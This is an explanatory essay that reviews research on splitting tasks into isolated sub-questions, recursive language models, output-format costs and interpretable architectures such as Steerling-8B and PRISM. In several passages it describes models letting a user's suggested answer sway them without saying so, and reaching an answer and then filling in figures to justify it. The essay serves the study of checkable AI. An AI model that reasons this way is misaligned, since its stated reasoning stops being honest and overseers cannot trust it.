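Ought (2018) wanted to know whether small pieces of work could go to "individual agents who don't know the big picture". In one early experiment, people took turns working on programming problems for ten minutes each, then passed their notes and code to someone new. The groups solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. A participant later recalled that reading the notes sometimes took the whole ten minutes. Progress was easiest when an earlier participant had left a self-contained job, such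 as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Participants could read the full problem, so the experiment limited their time but did not isolate them from the larger task.

Ought (2020) came closer to real isolation. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotes, and a second expert added quotes against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If their combined estimate for any step was too low, the whole argument counted as invalid.

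Accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the main claim, 65% when they also saw quotes, and 69% when the argument included the smaller claims. Rejecting every claim would have scored about 51%. These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the rules for combining estimates after seeing the results. With the smaller claims included, three other rules gave 55%, 59% and 67%. Under the rule that gave 69%, the judges accepted only 10 of the 24 true claims, and one false one.

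Some evidence was lost when the text was split up. One false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, was supported by quotes in which the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the clues to this were scattered through the review and hard to fit into a short quote. Ought notes that the probability of a claim can be above 0.6 given the quote alone, but below 0.1 given the quote and the full text. Judges also overlooked missing evidence, which contributed to eight of the nine false claims they accepted under one of the rules.

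In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu et al., 2021), OpenAI tried a similar design. A version of GPT-3 summarised short sections of a book, then summarised the summaries, and continued until only one was left. A person could check each summary against the short text it came from without reading the book. But people who had read the books rated only about 5% of the best model's summaries as highly as the average human-written one. The model may drop a detail in a mystery novel that turns out to matter many chapters later. It was also given summaries of earlier sections, so it summarised each section only partly in isolation. GPT-3 could not read a whole book at once, so the design could not be compared with an unconstrained baseline.

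### The cost for a language model

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen et al., 2023) measured how answering sub-questions in isolation affects performance relative to several baselines. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four datasets.

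In their isolated design, the model first lists sub-questions, some of which may refer to the answers of others. It then answers each sub-question that doesn't depend on an unanswered one, using a fresh context that contains no other part of the problem. It inserts these answers into the remaining sub-questions and repeats the process until it has enough information. In a final recombining step, the model receives the original question and all the sub-answers and chooses the final answer. For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model asks when each band formed, gets 1996 and 2004, and answers yes.

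The researchers compared this with three other methods that used the same 14 example questions. In few-shot prompting, the model answers directly. In chain of thought, it reasons before answering. In single-context decomposition, it writes sub-questions and answers them in one continuous text, with the original question still visible.

| Dataset | Few-shot | Chain of thought | Single-context decomposition | Isolated contexts |
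|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (facts combined in several steps) | 77.0% | 87.3% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| StrategyQA (implicit steps) | 79.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 83.0% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 88.0% | 91.0% | 90.3% | 85.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 74.7% | 78.7% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| Average | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |

Chain of thought scored 6.3 points higher than few-shot prompting, and answering sub-questions in isolation scored 2.1 points higher, about a third of that gain. The fraction is rough because, with 1,200 questions, a 2.1-point gain could be due to chance. The 4.2-point loss relative to chain of thought is less likely to be due to chance. Single-context decomposition lost only 0.4 points, so nearly all the loss came from hiding the context rather than from splitting the question.

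The loss also depended on the task. On HotpotQA and StrategyQA, whose questions split naturally into steps, isolation kept at least half of the gain from reasoning. On OpenBookQA, it did worse than answering directly. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that nobody could answer without more context, then asked them again without fixing them. They measured these losses by prompting the model, and expected that training might reduce them but did not test this.

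### What the isolation bought

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used four tests of whether the answer depended on the written reasoning.

| Test | Chain of thought | Single-context decomposition | Isolated contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy change when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Accuracy change when "A" is correct in every example | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |
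| Answers that change when a step is corrupted | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to truncated reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |

The first two tests add a hint that should not affect the answer. In one, the user suggests an answer that is always wrong. In the other, the correct option in every example is "A", which might lead the model to choose "A". The researchers never saw the model mention either hint in its reasoning. Averaged over both tests, accuracy fell by 11.3 points with chain of thought and by 3.6 points with isolation. Most of that difference comes from the suggested answers, and the researchers think the 2.1-point gain in the second test is noise.

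In the corruption test, a model inserts a mistake into one step, the later steps are regenerated, and the recombining step produces an answer from the result. An unchanged answer suggests that the model did not use its reasoning, although the mistake might also have been irrelevant. In the truncation test, the model answers before seeing any of the reasoning, then again after each additional step. The score is roughly the average percentage of these early answers that differ from the final one. A low score suggests that the model's answer was settled before it saw most of the reasoning.

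Single-context decomposition uses the question-and-answer format without isolation, which helps separate the effects of the two. The format accounts for most of the improvement on corrupted steps, raising the rate from 9.6% to 28.7% on its own. It hardly improved the truncation score, and it made the model more susceptible to suggested answers. Isolation reduced the effect of those suggestions.

Isolation did not remove the hint's effect, because the steps that write the sub-questions and recombine the sub-answers both still receive the user's suggestion. When recombining, the model can ignore sub-answers that do not fit the suggestion, or choose without explanation among several options that the sub-answers support. The recombining step needs some form of the question, but not the user's opinion. For example, "Is the first date earlier than the second?" would be enough.

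The sub-answers in this experiment also came from the model's memory. Isolation gives a reader good reason to think that the full question didn't influence the answer "1996", but the reader still has to look up when The Shins formed to check it.

### How errors add up

Splitting a task creates more places for it to fail. If an answer needs ten steps and each is right 98% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, assuming the errors are independent and no later step corrects them.

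Small steps also make it cheap to repeat work. Suppose three workers do each step and the majority wins. A step now fails only if at least two workers get it wrong, so it succeeds with probability

3 × 0.98² × 0.02 + 0.98³ = 99.88%.

All ten steps then succeed 98.8% of the time, with three times as many calls, but only if the workers make their mistakes independently. If all three always make the same mistakes, the success rate stays at 81.7%. If all three share half of their mistakes, it is about 90%.

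*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Models working through the puzzle in one go had usually failed beyond five or six disks.

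In their system, MAKER, each call makes one move. The model receives the current position, the previous move and a general strategy for the puzzle, then returns the next move and the resulting position. The system keeps sampling answers until one leads every other by k votes. If each sample is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of completing all s steps is

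(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

With one error per thousand samples, taking a single sample at each step would almost certainly lead to an error somewhere in the million moves. Requiring a lead of two votes would succeed about 35% of the time, and requiring a lead of three would succeed about 99.9% of the time. MAKER used a lead of three with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, and solved the puzzle without an error.

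The required voting lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. At a lead of three, the system still needs at least three million calls. The calculated cost grows exponentially with the number of moves given to each worker at a time, because two samples' votes count together only if the samples agree on the entire sequence.

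The errors were not fully independent. If they had been, at most one or two steps should have had mistakes in both of their first two votes. Many more did when the system accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such answers reduced these double errors, which suggests that they often came from the same kind of confusion. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting. The errors were independent enough for this task, but the result provides little evidence about steps that every copy of a model would misread. For example, if the 2025 profit includes the sale of a warehouse and the sub-question doesn't mention it, three workers could all return 30.

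The puzzle is also unusually well suited to this method. The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and every step has exactly one right answer that software can compare. They acknowledge that a short ordinary program could produce all the moves with almost no computation. They chose the puzzle to test whether a model can carry out a known plan, so MAKER doesn't show that a model can find a good way to split an open question.

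### When hiding context improves accuracy

Extra context can reduce accuracy. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five models olympiad-level mathematics problems either alone or with a second, unrelated problem in the same message. Accuracy per problem was 10 to 20 points lower when the problems were paired. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 82.8% to 67.0%, and it used 41% fewer reasoning tokens per problem. On graduate-level science questions, the loss ranged from 0.2 to 14.3 points.

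The models seem to check their work less when their context contains irrelevant text. In one experiment, the researchers removed the end of a model's reasoning and had it continue. With 16,000 irrelevant tokens before the problem, it stopped within the next 64 tokens in 46% of cases, compared with 21% without them. Answering each sub-question in a fresh context avoids this problem. But unlike the irrelevant text in these tests, the rest of a question often helps a worker understand its part.

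In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) use separate contexts to handle very long inputs. Their system stores the input as a variable in a Python environment. The main model initially sees only the input's length, a short sample and instructions for reading it. It then writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and can send each piece to another model. The table shows scores and average cost per question, with GPT-5 as the main model and GPT-5-mini answering the sub-calls.

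| Task | GPT-5 given the text directly | Text in a variable, no sub-calls | Text in a variable, with sub-calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about large code collections | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 0.0 (too long) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| Labelling and counting entries | 44.0 ($0.14) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
| Comparing all pairs of entries | 0.1 ($0.16) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

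On the first two tasks, most of the gain came from storing the text in a variable, which let the model handle inputs too long for its context. The sub-calls added only three or four points. They mattered more on the last two tasks, where the answer depends on nearly every entry. On questions that required counting entries, the method cost about three times as much as asking GPT-5 directly and scored 12 points higher, a gain of six questions out of 50. With the open model Qwen3-Coder, sub-calls lowered the score on code questions from 66.0 to 56.0.

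### Recursion in theory and in training

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) study a simpler system in which a model can pause, open a fresh context for a sub-problem, and get back only the answer. The fresh context can also open others. They prove that this greatly reduces how much text the model must hold in context at once. For an input of length n and any S(n) that is at least n, the recursive system can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in S(n), while keeping each context within a constant multiple of S(n).

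A model can reconstruct a long computation from small questions. To find what a computer's memory holds at one position after step 1,000, the model generates sub-questions about a few positions after step 999, and so on back to the start. The context for each question needs only the input and a note of the step and position. The length of the note grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so for a million steps, the step number takes about 20 binary digits.

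The theorem covers the size of each context but not the total work. The system may answer the same sub-question repeatedly in different contexts. If every question led to three more, going back ten steps would take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 calls at the last level alone. Storing earlier answers would reduce the repetition, but the basic system does not store them. The theorem also proves only that a suitable division exists. A real model has to find it and answer the sub-questions correctly.

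In one experiment, a model with three billion weights learned to solve logic puzzles by trying values and backtracking. It scored 98% on easy puzzles, 95% on medium ones and 64% on hard ones, while the much larger Qwen3-235B scored 88.0%, 64.8% and 51.4%. The small model had trained on easy and medium puzzles of this kind and the larger one had only a prompt, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of recursion from the effect of training.

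Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. They trained the same small network in two ways on nested arithmetic problems where only the last digit of each result is kept. For add(square(double(2)), 1), the steps give 4, then 6 (from 16), then 7. The chain-of-thought version saw the whole calculation so far, while the recursive version saw only the sub-problem it was working on.

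With enough training data, both versions were almost perfect on new problems of familiar length. When the calculations were 1.25 to 1.5 times as long as any in training, the recursive version scored 99.3% and the chain-of-thought version 24.5%. On calculations more than five times as long, they scored 76.4% and 9.7%. Random guessing would score about 10%.

The training data also contained planted shortcuts. In one case, a number from deep inside the calculation always matched the final answer during training but not in the test. The chain-of-thought version copied this number in 92.7% of test cases and got 7.0% right. The recursive version did not have access to the number while working on other sub-problems and got 87.3% right. Across six kinds of shortcut, the recursive version scored at least 86.0% and the chain-of-thought version at most 14.7%.

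Factored cognition offers the same protection against a user's hint. Here, the protection came with higher accuracy on unfamiliar problems and almost no loss on familiar ones. But the networks were tiny, and the arithmetic splits perfectly because the value of double(2) never depends on the expression around it. Ought's film reviews were difficult because the meaning of a quote did depend on the text around it.

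### The overhead of multiple agents

Many current systems divide work among agents for speed or accuracy. Tran and Kiela's comparison of a single model with a pipeline suggested that much of the apparent benefit disappears when both have the same budget. Google researchers compared several ways of organising agents in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). A central coordinator improved results on financial analysis by about 81% in relative terms, because agents could examine different parts of the problem in parallel. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every multi-agent design did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Dividing such a task uses tokens on messages and gives each agent less of the information it needs.

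Reading those messages can be a large part of the overhead. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) attributes the falling returns of earlier systems to agents reading unlimited amounts of one another's output. The paper's own system kept improving as the number of agents grew to 128.

Putting the work back into one context often takes fewer tokens than answering sub-questions in isolation. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that one agent with a library of skills can come close to a multi-agent system with far fewer tokens and less delay, though it starts to choose the wrong skills when many of them are similar. In *Complexity Agnostic Recursive Decomposition of Thoughts* (Qasim, Zhang and Rehman, 2026), a small model scored 89.2% on school word problems with 921 tokens when it split them into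 steps, and 87.5% with 1,798 tokens when it did not. Each step could see the whole problem and all earlier answers. Someone interested only in accuracy and efficiency therefore has little reason to hide the question from the workers, and sometimes has a reason to show it to them.

### Which systems remain checkable

MAKER's design makes its answers checkable. Each move comes from a model call given only the strategy, the position and the last move, and software assembles the final answer from the moves that win the vote. No later model can replace that answer, and a reader can check any move against the rules of the puzzle.

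Recursive language models give readers a useful record of their code and sub-calls, but they have no bottleneck. The main model receives the question, can print parts of the text, and can include the question or a preferred conclusion in any sub-call. It can also write the final answer itself instead of returning a value that the code computed.

Yang, Srebro and Li gave up isolation in a different way in their recursive logic solver, adding the complete puzzle to every context so that each sub-task included the overall goal. This doesn't matter much for a puzzle, because there is no user to please, but in a system that answers people's questions, the same change would show every worker the hint.

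Their experiment with the game of Go, on a 4 × 4 board, kept the contexts separate. Each context received a board position and returned only whether the player to move could force a win. Chain of thought gave the right final answer for 96.9% of positions and the recursive version for 99.2%. The researchers then counted an answer only if software could replay the written search and confirm that every move was legal and every conclusion followed. By this stricter measure, chain of thought scored 81.6% and the recursive version 96.9%. Chain of thought gave a right answer without a valid argument for about one in seven positions, compared with about one in forty for the recursive version. The software could make this check because an exact solver had already worked out the value of every position, which nobody can do for a question about a company's prospects.

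## Do the costs shrink as models improve?

Most of the performance losses reported so far come from small or older models. They may not apply to the strongest systems of late 2026, because the loss from a given design may change as models improve. Two well-known arguments lead to opposite expectations about how it changes.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton argued that general methods that make use of growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers made early gains by building their own understanding into their systems, but systems that relied on larger-scale search and learning later outperformed them. By this reasoning, a fixed layout of modules or a fixed list of concepts should reduce performance more as models grow, because it keeps models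 from using better methods they could learn.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that people often assume, without evidence, that interpretable models must be less accurate. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predict re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used by US courts. Many models usually fit the same data about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one is interpretable.

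Neither argument settles the question for language models. Rudin's strongest examples are tables whose columns already mean something to people, while a language model has to learn its own representation of text. Sutton's lesson is about built-in knowledge, and some checkable designs contain very little of it. For example, a design that accepts only an interpreter's output as the answer still lets the model write any program.

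### The cost of following a format

Programs, tool calls and quotes with document identifiers all have to follow a fixed format. A format does not control what evidence a model uses, but researchers have measured the performance loss from fixed formats on more models than the loss from most complete designs.

Lee and colleagues compared free-text answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. The table shows the average change in accuracy over all tasks and formats for eight of their ten models. None of the models could reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering.

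| Model | Accuracy in free text | Change when the prompt requests a format | Change when software also enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (open) | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B (open) | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B (open) | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B (open) | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5-nano (closed) | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano (closed) | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
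| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (closed) | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The larger model lost less in both open families, though the two OLMo models also differ in version. GPT-5-nano lost accuracy when the prompt requested a format, while the newer GPT-5.4-nano gained, mostly on the logic puzzles. But GPT-5.4-nano did very badly when software enforced formats other than JSON, and its accuracy on mathematics in XML fell by 59.4 points. Lee and colleagues regard this as a fault specific to that model, but it shows that a newer model can follow a format well when asked and still fail when software enforces it.

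In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) questions whether strong closed models avoid the loss in performance. Fan used 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and instructed the model to give its understanding of the problem, the known values, its approach, a solution with each step verified, and the answer, all in JSON. A control prompt requested the same content in prose, which separates the effect of the format from that of the longer instructions.

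| Model | Ordinary chain of thought | Same content as JSON, in prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Using JSON did not hurt Sonnet 4.6's accuracy but lowered Haiku 4.5's by about 36 points. On easy school word problems, it changed no model's accuracy by more than 4 points.

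Haiku's result seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found that the same model did slightly better with JSON on mathematics. Much of the difference probably comes from the token limit. Fan attributes Haiku's loss largely to truncation, where the model reached the limit before finishing its answer. Fan's problems were also harder on average, and the JSON had many fields to fill in. A higher limit would presumably recover much of Haiku's lost accuracy, but the longer answers would cost more. Truncation does not explain the result for GPT-4o-mini, which still lost 28 points with four times the token limit and no truncated answers.

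Fan proposes that following a format uses capacity that a model also needs for reasoning, so only models with capacity to spare can do both. But Sonnet and Haiku scored almost the same in ordinary chain of thought, and Fan acknowledges that accuracy alone does not predict how well a model handles a format. Without another way to measure spare capacity in advance, the theory can explain almost any result, because one can always conclude that a model that lost accuracy had too little.

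Fan tested a stronger model near its limits by giving Claude Opus 4.7 problems from the AIME. Its accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, a net loss of seven problems out of 133. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% to 14% of the time, depending on how many answers went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. The result is a reason to test strong models on harder problems, but weak evidence that JSON lowers accuracy.

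Small models have more trouble answering correctly in a required structure. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion weights on simple arithmetic, logic and text tasks. When the prompt requested JSON but software did not enforce it, 61.5% of outputs had the required structure and 19.7% contained the right answer. When software enforced the structure, all the outputs had it, but only 11.0% were right.

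The loss affects people reading the answers more than programs using them, because many of the right answers under the looser prompt were in malformed JSON that a program could not use. If only usable right answers count, accuracy fell by one point, from 12.0% to 11.0%.

A calendar task isolates the effect on content better, because every output was well formed with or without enforcement. A model with 1.5 billion parameters turned requests into calendar entries, getting 91.5% right when the prompt asked for JSON and 48.0% when software enforced the format. Nearly all the errors under enforcement were wrong durations, such as a valid 180-minute entry for a meeting requested as 30 minutes.

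In Ray's tests, the accuracy loss from enforcement did not shrink steadily as models grew. Qwen models lost 11.9 points at 0.5 billion weights, 20.0 at 1.5 billion and 15.3 at 3 billion. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion weights, gained accuracy from enforcement because it did so poorly when only asked for JSON.

Tool calls can lower accuracy even more than JSON if they leave a model no room to reason. When Fan required GPT-4o-mini to answer the hard mathematics problems through a function call, it usually wrote only the call, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. When the call was optional, the model mostly answered without it and scored 57%.

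### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

The usual remedy is to let the model reason freely and put the result into the required format afterwards. In a separate set of runs on the hard mathematics problems, Fan found that this raised Haiku 4.5's score from 54.3% to 82.0% and GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%. With ordinary chain of thought, the models scored 89.0% and 59.6% respectively, so the remedy recovered 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's.

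Lee and colleagues likewise recovered most of the lost accuracy in open models, either by reformatting a finished answer in a second call or by letting the model think before it answered. But thinking first did not help with writing. Qwen3-32B's writing score fell by 6.8 points when it wrote directly in LaTeX, and by 8.4 points when it could think first. Converting a finished text to LaTeX lowered the score by only 0.5 points. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem before it has to use the required format, but it still has to write an essay in that format.

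The remedy works well when the format only affects presentation. But in a system meant to be checkable, it again lets the model reach its answer through reasoning that isn't checked. Suppose the output must contain the margin for 2024, the margin for 2025, and whether the margin rose. A model that reasons freely might settle on "yes" because the user expects a rise, then fill in 10%, 12% and "yes". The free reasoning produced both the figures and the answer, so the answer need not depend on the figures.

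Software can close part of this route by computing the answer from the record, for example by comparing the two margins and ignoring the model's "yes". The answer would then depend only on the recorded figures, which the model could still fill in using free reasoning. But the model could also choose figures that lead to an answer it had already reached, as a selector can when it picks a snippet. Fan and Lee and colleagues scored the models' own answers, so their results do not show how accurate the answers would be if software derived them from the other fields.

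The remedy also makes results for newer models harder to interpret. Many of these models reason at length before answering, so they may appear to follow a format without performing worse because they do most of their reasoning before the format applies. THINC, the method for reasoning in code, is a better test of the constraint itself because it allows no prose after a short plan.

### The concept layer in Steerling-8B

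Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, puts the traceable structure inside the network, where it doesn't restrict the format of the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion weights that the company trained from scratch. An automatic system first labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with concepts from a library of over 33,000, including topics such as tourism and features of style such as sarcasm.

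At each position in the text, a language model computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that it uses to score every possible token. Steerling-8B splits its final hidden state h into three parts:

h = k + u + r.

Here k is a weighted sum of directions that represent labelled concepts, and u is a similar sum for about 101,000 concepts the model learned without labels. The remainder, r, is called the residual.

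The score of a token y is the product of h and a list of weights for that token, W(y). Since this last step is linear, the score splits in the same way:

score(y) = k·W(y) + u·W(y) + r·W(y).

The first two terms split into one contribution for each concept. For example, if the token "rose" has a score of 5.0, the labelled concepts might contribute 2.0, the unlabelled ones 2.5 and the residual 0.5. These parts add up exactly to the score, and there is no need to estimate each concept's effect.

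However, the sum is exact for any choice of concepts, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. If the layer picked concepts at random and they contributed −0.7 in total, the residual would be 5.7 and the sum would still be 5.0. An exact sum is therefore not evidence that the concepts describe what the network was doing. The explanation is informative only if the residual is small and the concepts match their labels.

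Training rewards the model for detecting the labelled concepts and randomly drops the residual so that the model relies on it less. In the finished model, concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions, by the company's measure. But this figure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, so a reader who looks only at the labelled ones may see much less of what makes up the score.

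The layer also traces answers to concepts rather than to the evidence in a document. In one of the company's examples, a user asks about putting all their savings into one stock, and the leading concepts are "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". A concept such as company earnings could contribute to the margin answer in much the same way whether the model had read the 2025 profit as 30 or as 22.

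Steerling-8B also traces answers to words in the prompt and to passages in the training data. It estimates the influence of prompt words from how the score changes as each word is gradually blanked out. For the training data, it finds similar passages, but the company says this does not show that those passages caused the answer.

### How the cost changes with scale

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) called the cost of the concept layer a "fixed tax" in an earlier post, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. They compared models of three sizes with and without the layer and found that both versions improved nearly in parallel as computation increased, with a small constant penalty for the layer.

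The company's technical report tests this in a larger set of runs. It covers ordinary models, which predict one token at a time, and diffusion models like Steerling-8B, which fill in blanked-out tokens in blocks. The measure is loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the actual text. For each type, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

loss = a·C^b,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. A more negative b means that loss falls faster.

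| Model type | b without concepts | b with concepts | Fall in loss per tenfold increase in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.060 | −0.070 | 12.9% without, 14.9% with |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 11.5% without, 15.3% with |

Although the models with concepts appear to catch up as computation grows, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* does not conclude that they do, because the concept library is the same size in every model. The concept layer accounts for about 89% of the weights in a model with ten million weights, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest models at a disadvantage and makes the later improvement look steeper.

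Guide Labs concludes that the concept layer adds a small, fixed offset over three orders of magnitude of computation. The offset it reports is the change in the exponents, not a fixed difference in loss. The runs also cover a narrower range than that, a factor of about 50. Models without concepts used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, and models with concepts used between 10¹⁹ and 3.1 × 10²⁰, so the two groups overlap over a factor of only ten. Within this range, there is no sign that the layer reduces performance more as computation increases. Steerling-8B used far more computation, 7.6 × 10²², but there is no matching model without the concept layer to compare it with.

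The company also used the small runs to predict Steerling-8B's loss. The better of two fitted curves predicted 2.61, and a plain power law predicted about 2.25. The actual loss was 2.72. The company could roughly predict the loss of the model with concepts, but not how much of that loss the concepts caused.

Some problems appeared only in the full training run. About halfway through, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, began to fall, eventually dropping about a quarter below its peak. The company attributes this to blanking out too much of the text in training, a schedule that had looked slightly better in small tests. Later in the run, labelled and unlabelled concepts began to encode overlapping information. Further training largely reversed the fall in MMLU and reduced the overlap, but both problems are a reason for caution about predictions from small models.

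### What the benchmark gap measures

Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while the six other models averaged 57.8%, a gap of about 6 points, or 11% of the other models' score. Steerling-8B beat Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but was almost 16 points behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3%).

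This comparison does not isolate how much interpretability lowers performance. The other models used more computation, different training data and, in most cases, a different way of generating text. With equal computation, Steerling-8B might have come closer to them. But the other models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the gap between Steerling-8B and the best models of late 2026 would be much larger, for reasons unrelated to the concept layer.

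A smaller experiment in the same report comes closer to measuring how much a real bottleneck reduces accuracy. The 2025 post described a layer without a residual, in which every prediction had to go through concepts. The later report compared versions with and without the residual in a model with about 1.5 billion weights. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, accuracy levelled off at about 31% without the residual and 36% with it. Guessing would score 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing.

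The company kept the residual in Steerling-8B because removing it hurt performance so much and because it was unsure how the loss would grow at larger scale. The nearly constant performance loss in the main runs therefore applies to a design with an uninterpreted route to the output. The company's results for the stricter design conflict. In its 2025 post, it reported only a small, nearly constant loss at three model sizes for the layer it described, but in the later experiment it found a large loss at one size.

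This fits a more general point in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) that models that predict only from named concepts usually lose some performance, because the concepts leave out information needed for the task. A larger concept library could reduce the loss, but a reader would then have more to examine.

### PRISM and the meaning of 5%

*PRISM* (Ley and Adebayo, 2025), another Guide Labs design, traces predictions to patterns in the training data. It replaces the labelled concepts with prototypes, each of which represents a cluster of similar passages. For every token, the model adds up the contributions of a small number of prototypes and a residual. The same algebra makes the sum exact, and the residual can again carry influences that no prototype explains.

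The comparison covers four model sizes, each trained with and without prototypes on the same ten billion tokens, so it is much better controlled than the one for Steerling-8B.

| Size of ordinary model | Loss, ordinary | Loss, PRISM | Increase in loss | Fall in average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights | 3.066 | 3.160 | 3.1% | 1.2 points |
| 355 million | 2.881 | 3.007 | 4.4% | 1.3 points |
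| 774 million | 2.784 | 2.911 | 4.6% | 1.8 points |
| 1.6 billion | 2.724 | 2.837 | 4.1% | 1.1 points |

As the company states, the loss stays within 5% of the ordinary models' loss at every size. The increase does not shrink steadily as the models get bigger, since it is larger in the biggest model than in the smallest.

A 5% increase in loss is also larger than it sounds, because loss falls slowly as models grow. The PRISM model with 1.6 billion weights has a higher loss (2.837) than the ordinary model with 774 million (2.784), so the increase from prototypes outweighs the reduction from doubling the model's size. PRISM compares better on benchmarks, where its largest model scored 44.7% and the ordinary model half its size scored 44.4%. Ley and Adebayo report that prototypes added less than 2% to training time, but matching the ordinary model's loss would take a considerably larger model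 or more training.

### Do the concepts carry the computation?

The forum post *Steerling-8B* objects that a model trained to match concept labels could appear interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The network before the concept layer receives the whole input and does nearly all the processing, so it could compute a decision first and then activate concepts that fit it.

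The technical report contains a partial answer. The concept directions enter the final sum, so if everything else stays fixed, removing a concept changes the score by exactly its stated contribution. The concept therefore does affect the output. But the report notes that a concept can carry information its label does not mention. For instance, a direction labelled "sports" might also encode a person's gender. The stated contribution would be correct, but a reader would misunderstand its cause.

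One of the company's experiments suggests that a model can perform well even when its concept labels are inaccurate. During training, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's own concept activations with the correct labels. When they phased this out completely, the model performed just as well, but the match between concept directions and their labels fell from about 3.7 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. A benchmark score therefore cannot show whether the labels still describe what the model is using.

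Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that this match improves with more training data, and that larger models are better at detecting concepts and at keeping labelled and unlabelled ones separate. These trends are evidence against the worry that larger models are necessarily harder to interpret. But the measures test whether the layer does what the company trained it to do, and don't cover the processing before that layer.

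The company has also tested whether adding a concept changes the text that Steerling-8B writes. A model rated the results from 0 to 2 on how strongly the concept appeared and on the quality of the writing. The final base model scored 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. An earlier version, tested before the last stage of training, scored 0.91 and 1.59 when the concept was described in the prompt instead. Adding a concept has a strong effect on the text, with some loss of quality. However, the method adds the concept's direction in earlier layers, so the result doesn't show that the concept layer normally controls the output.

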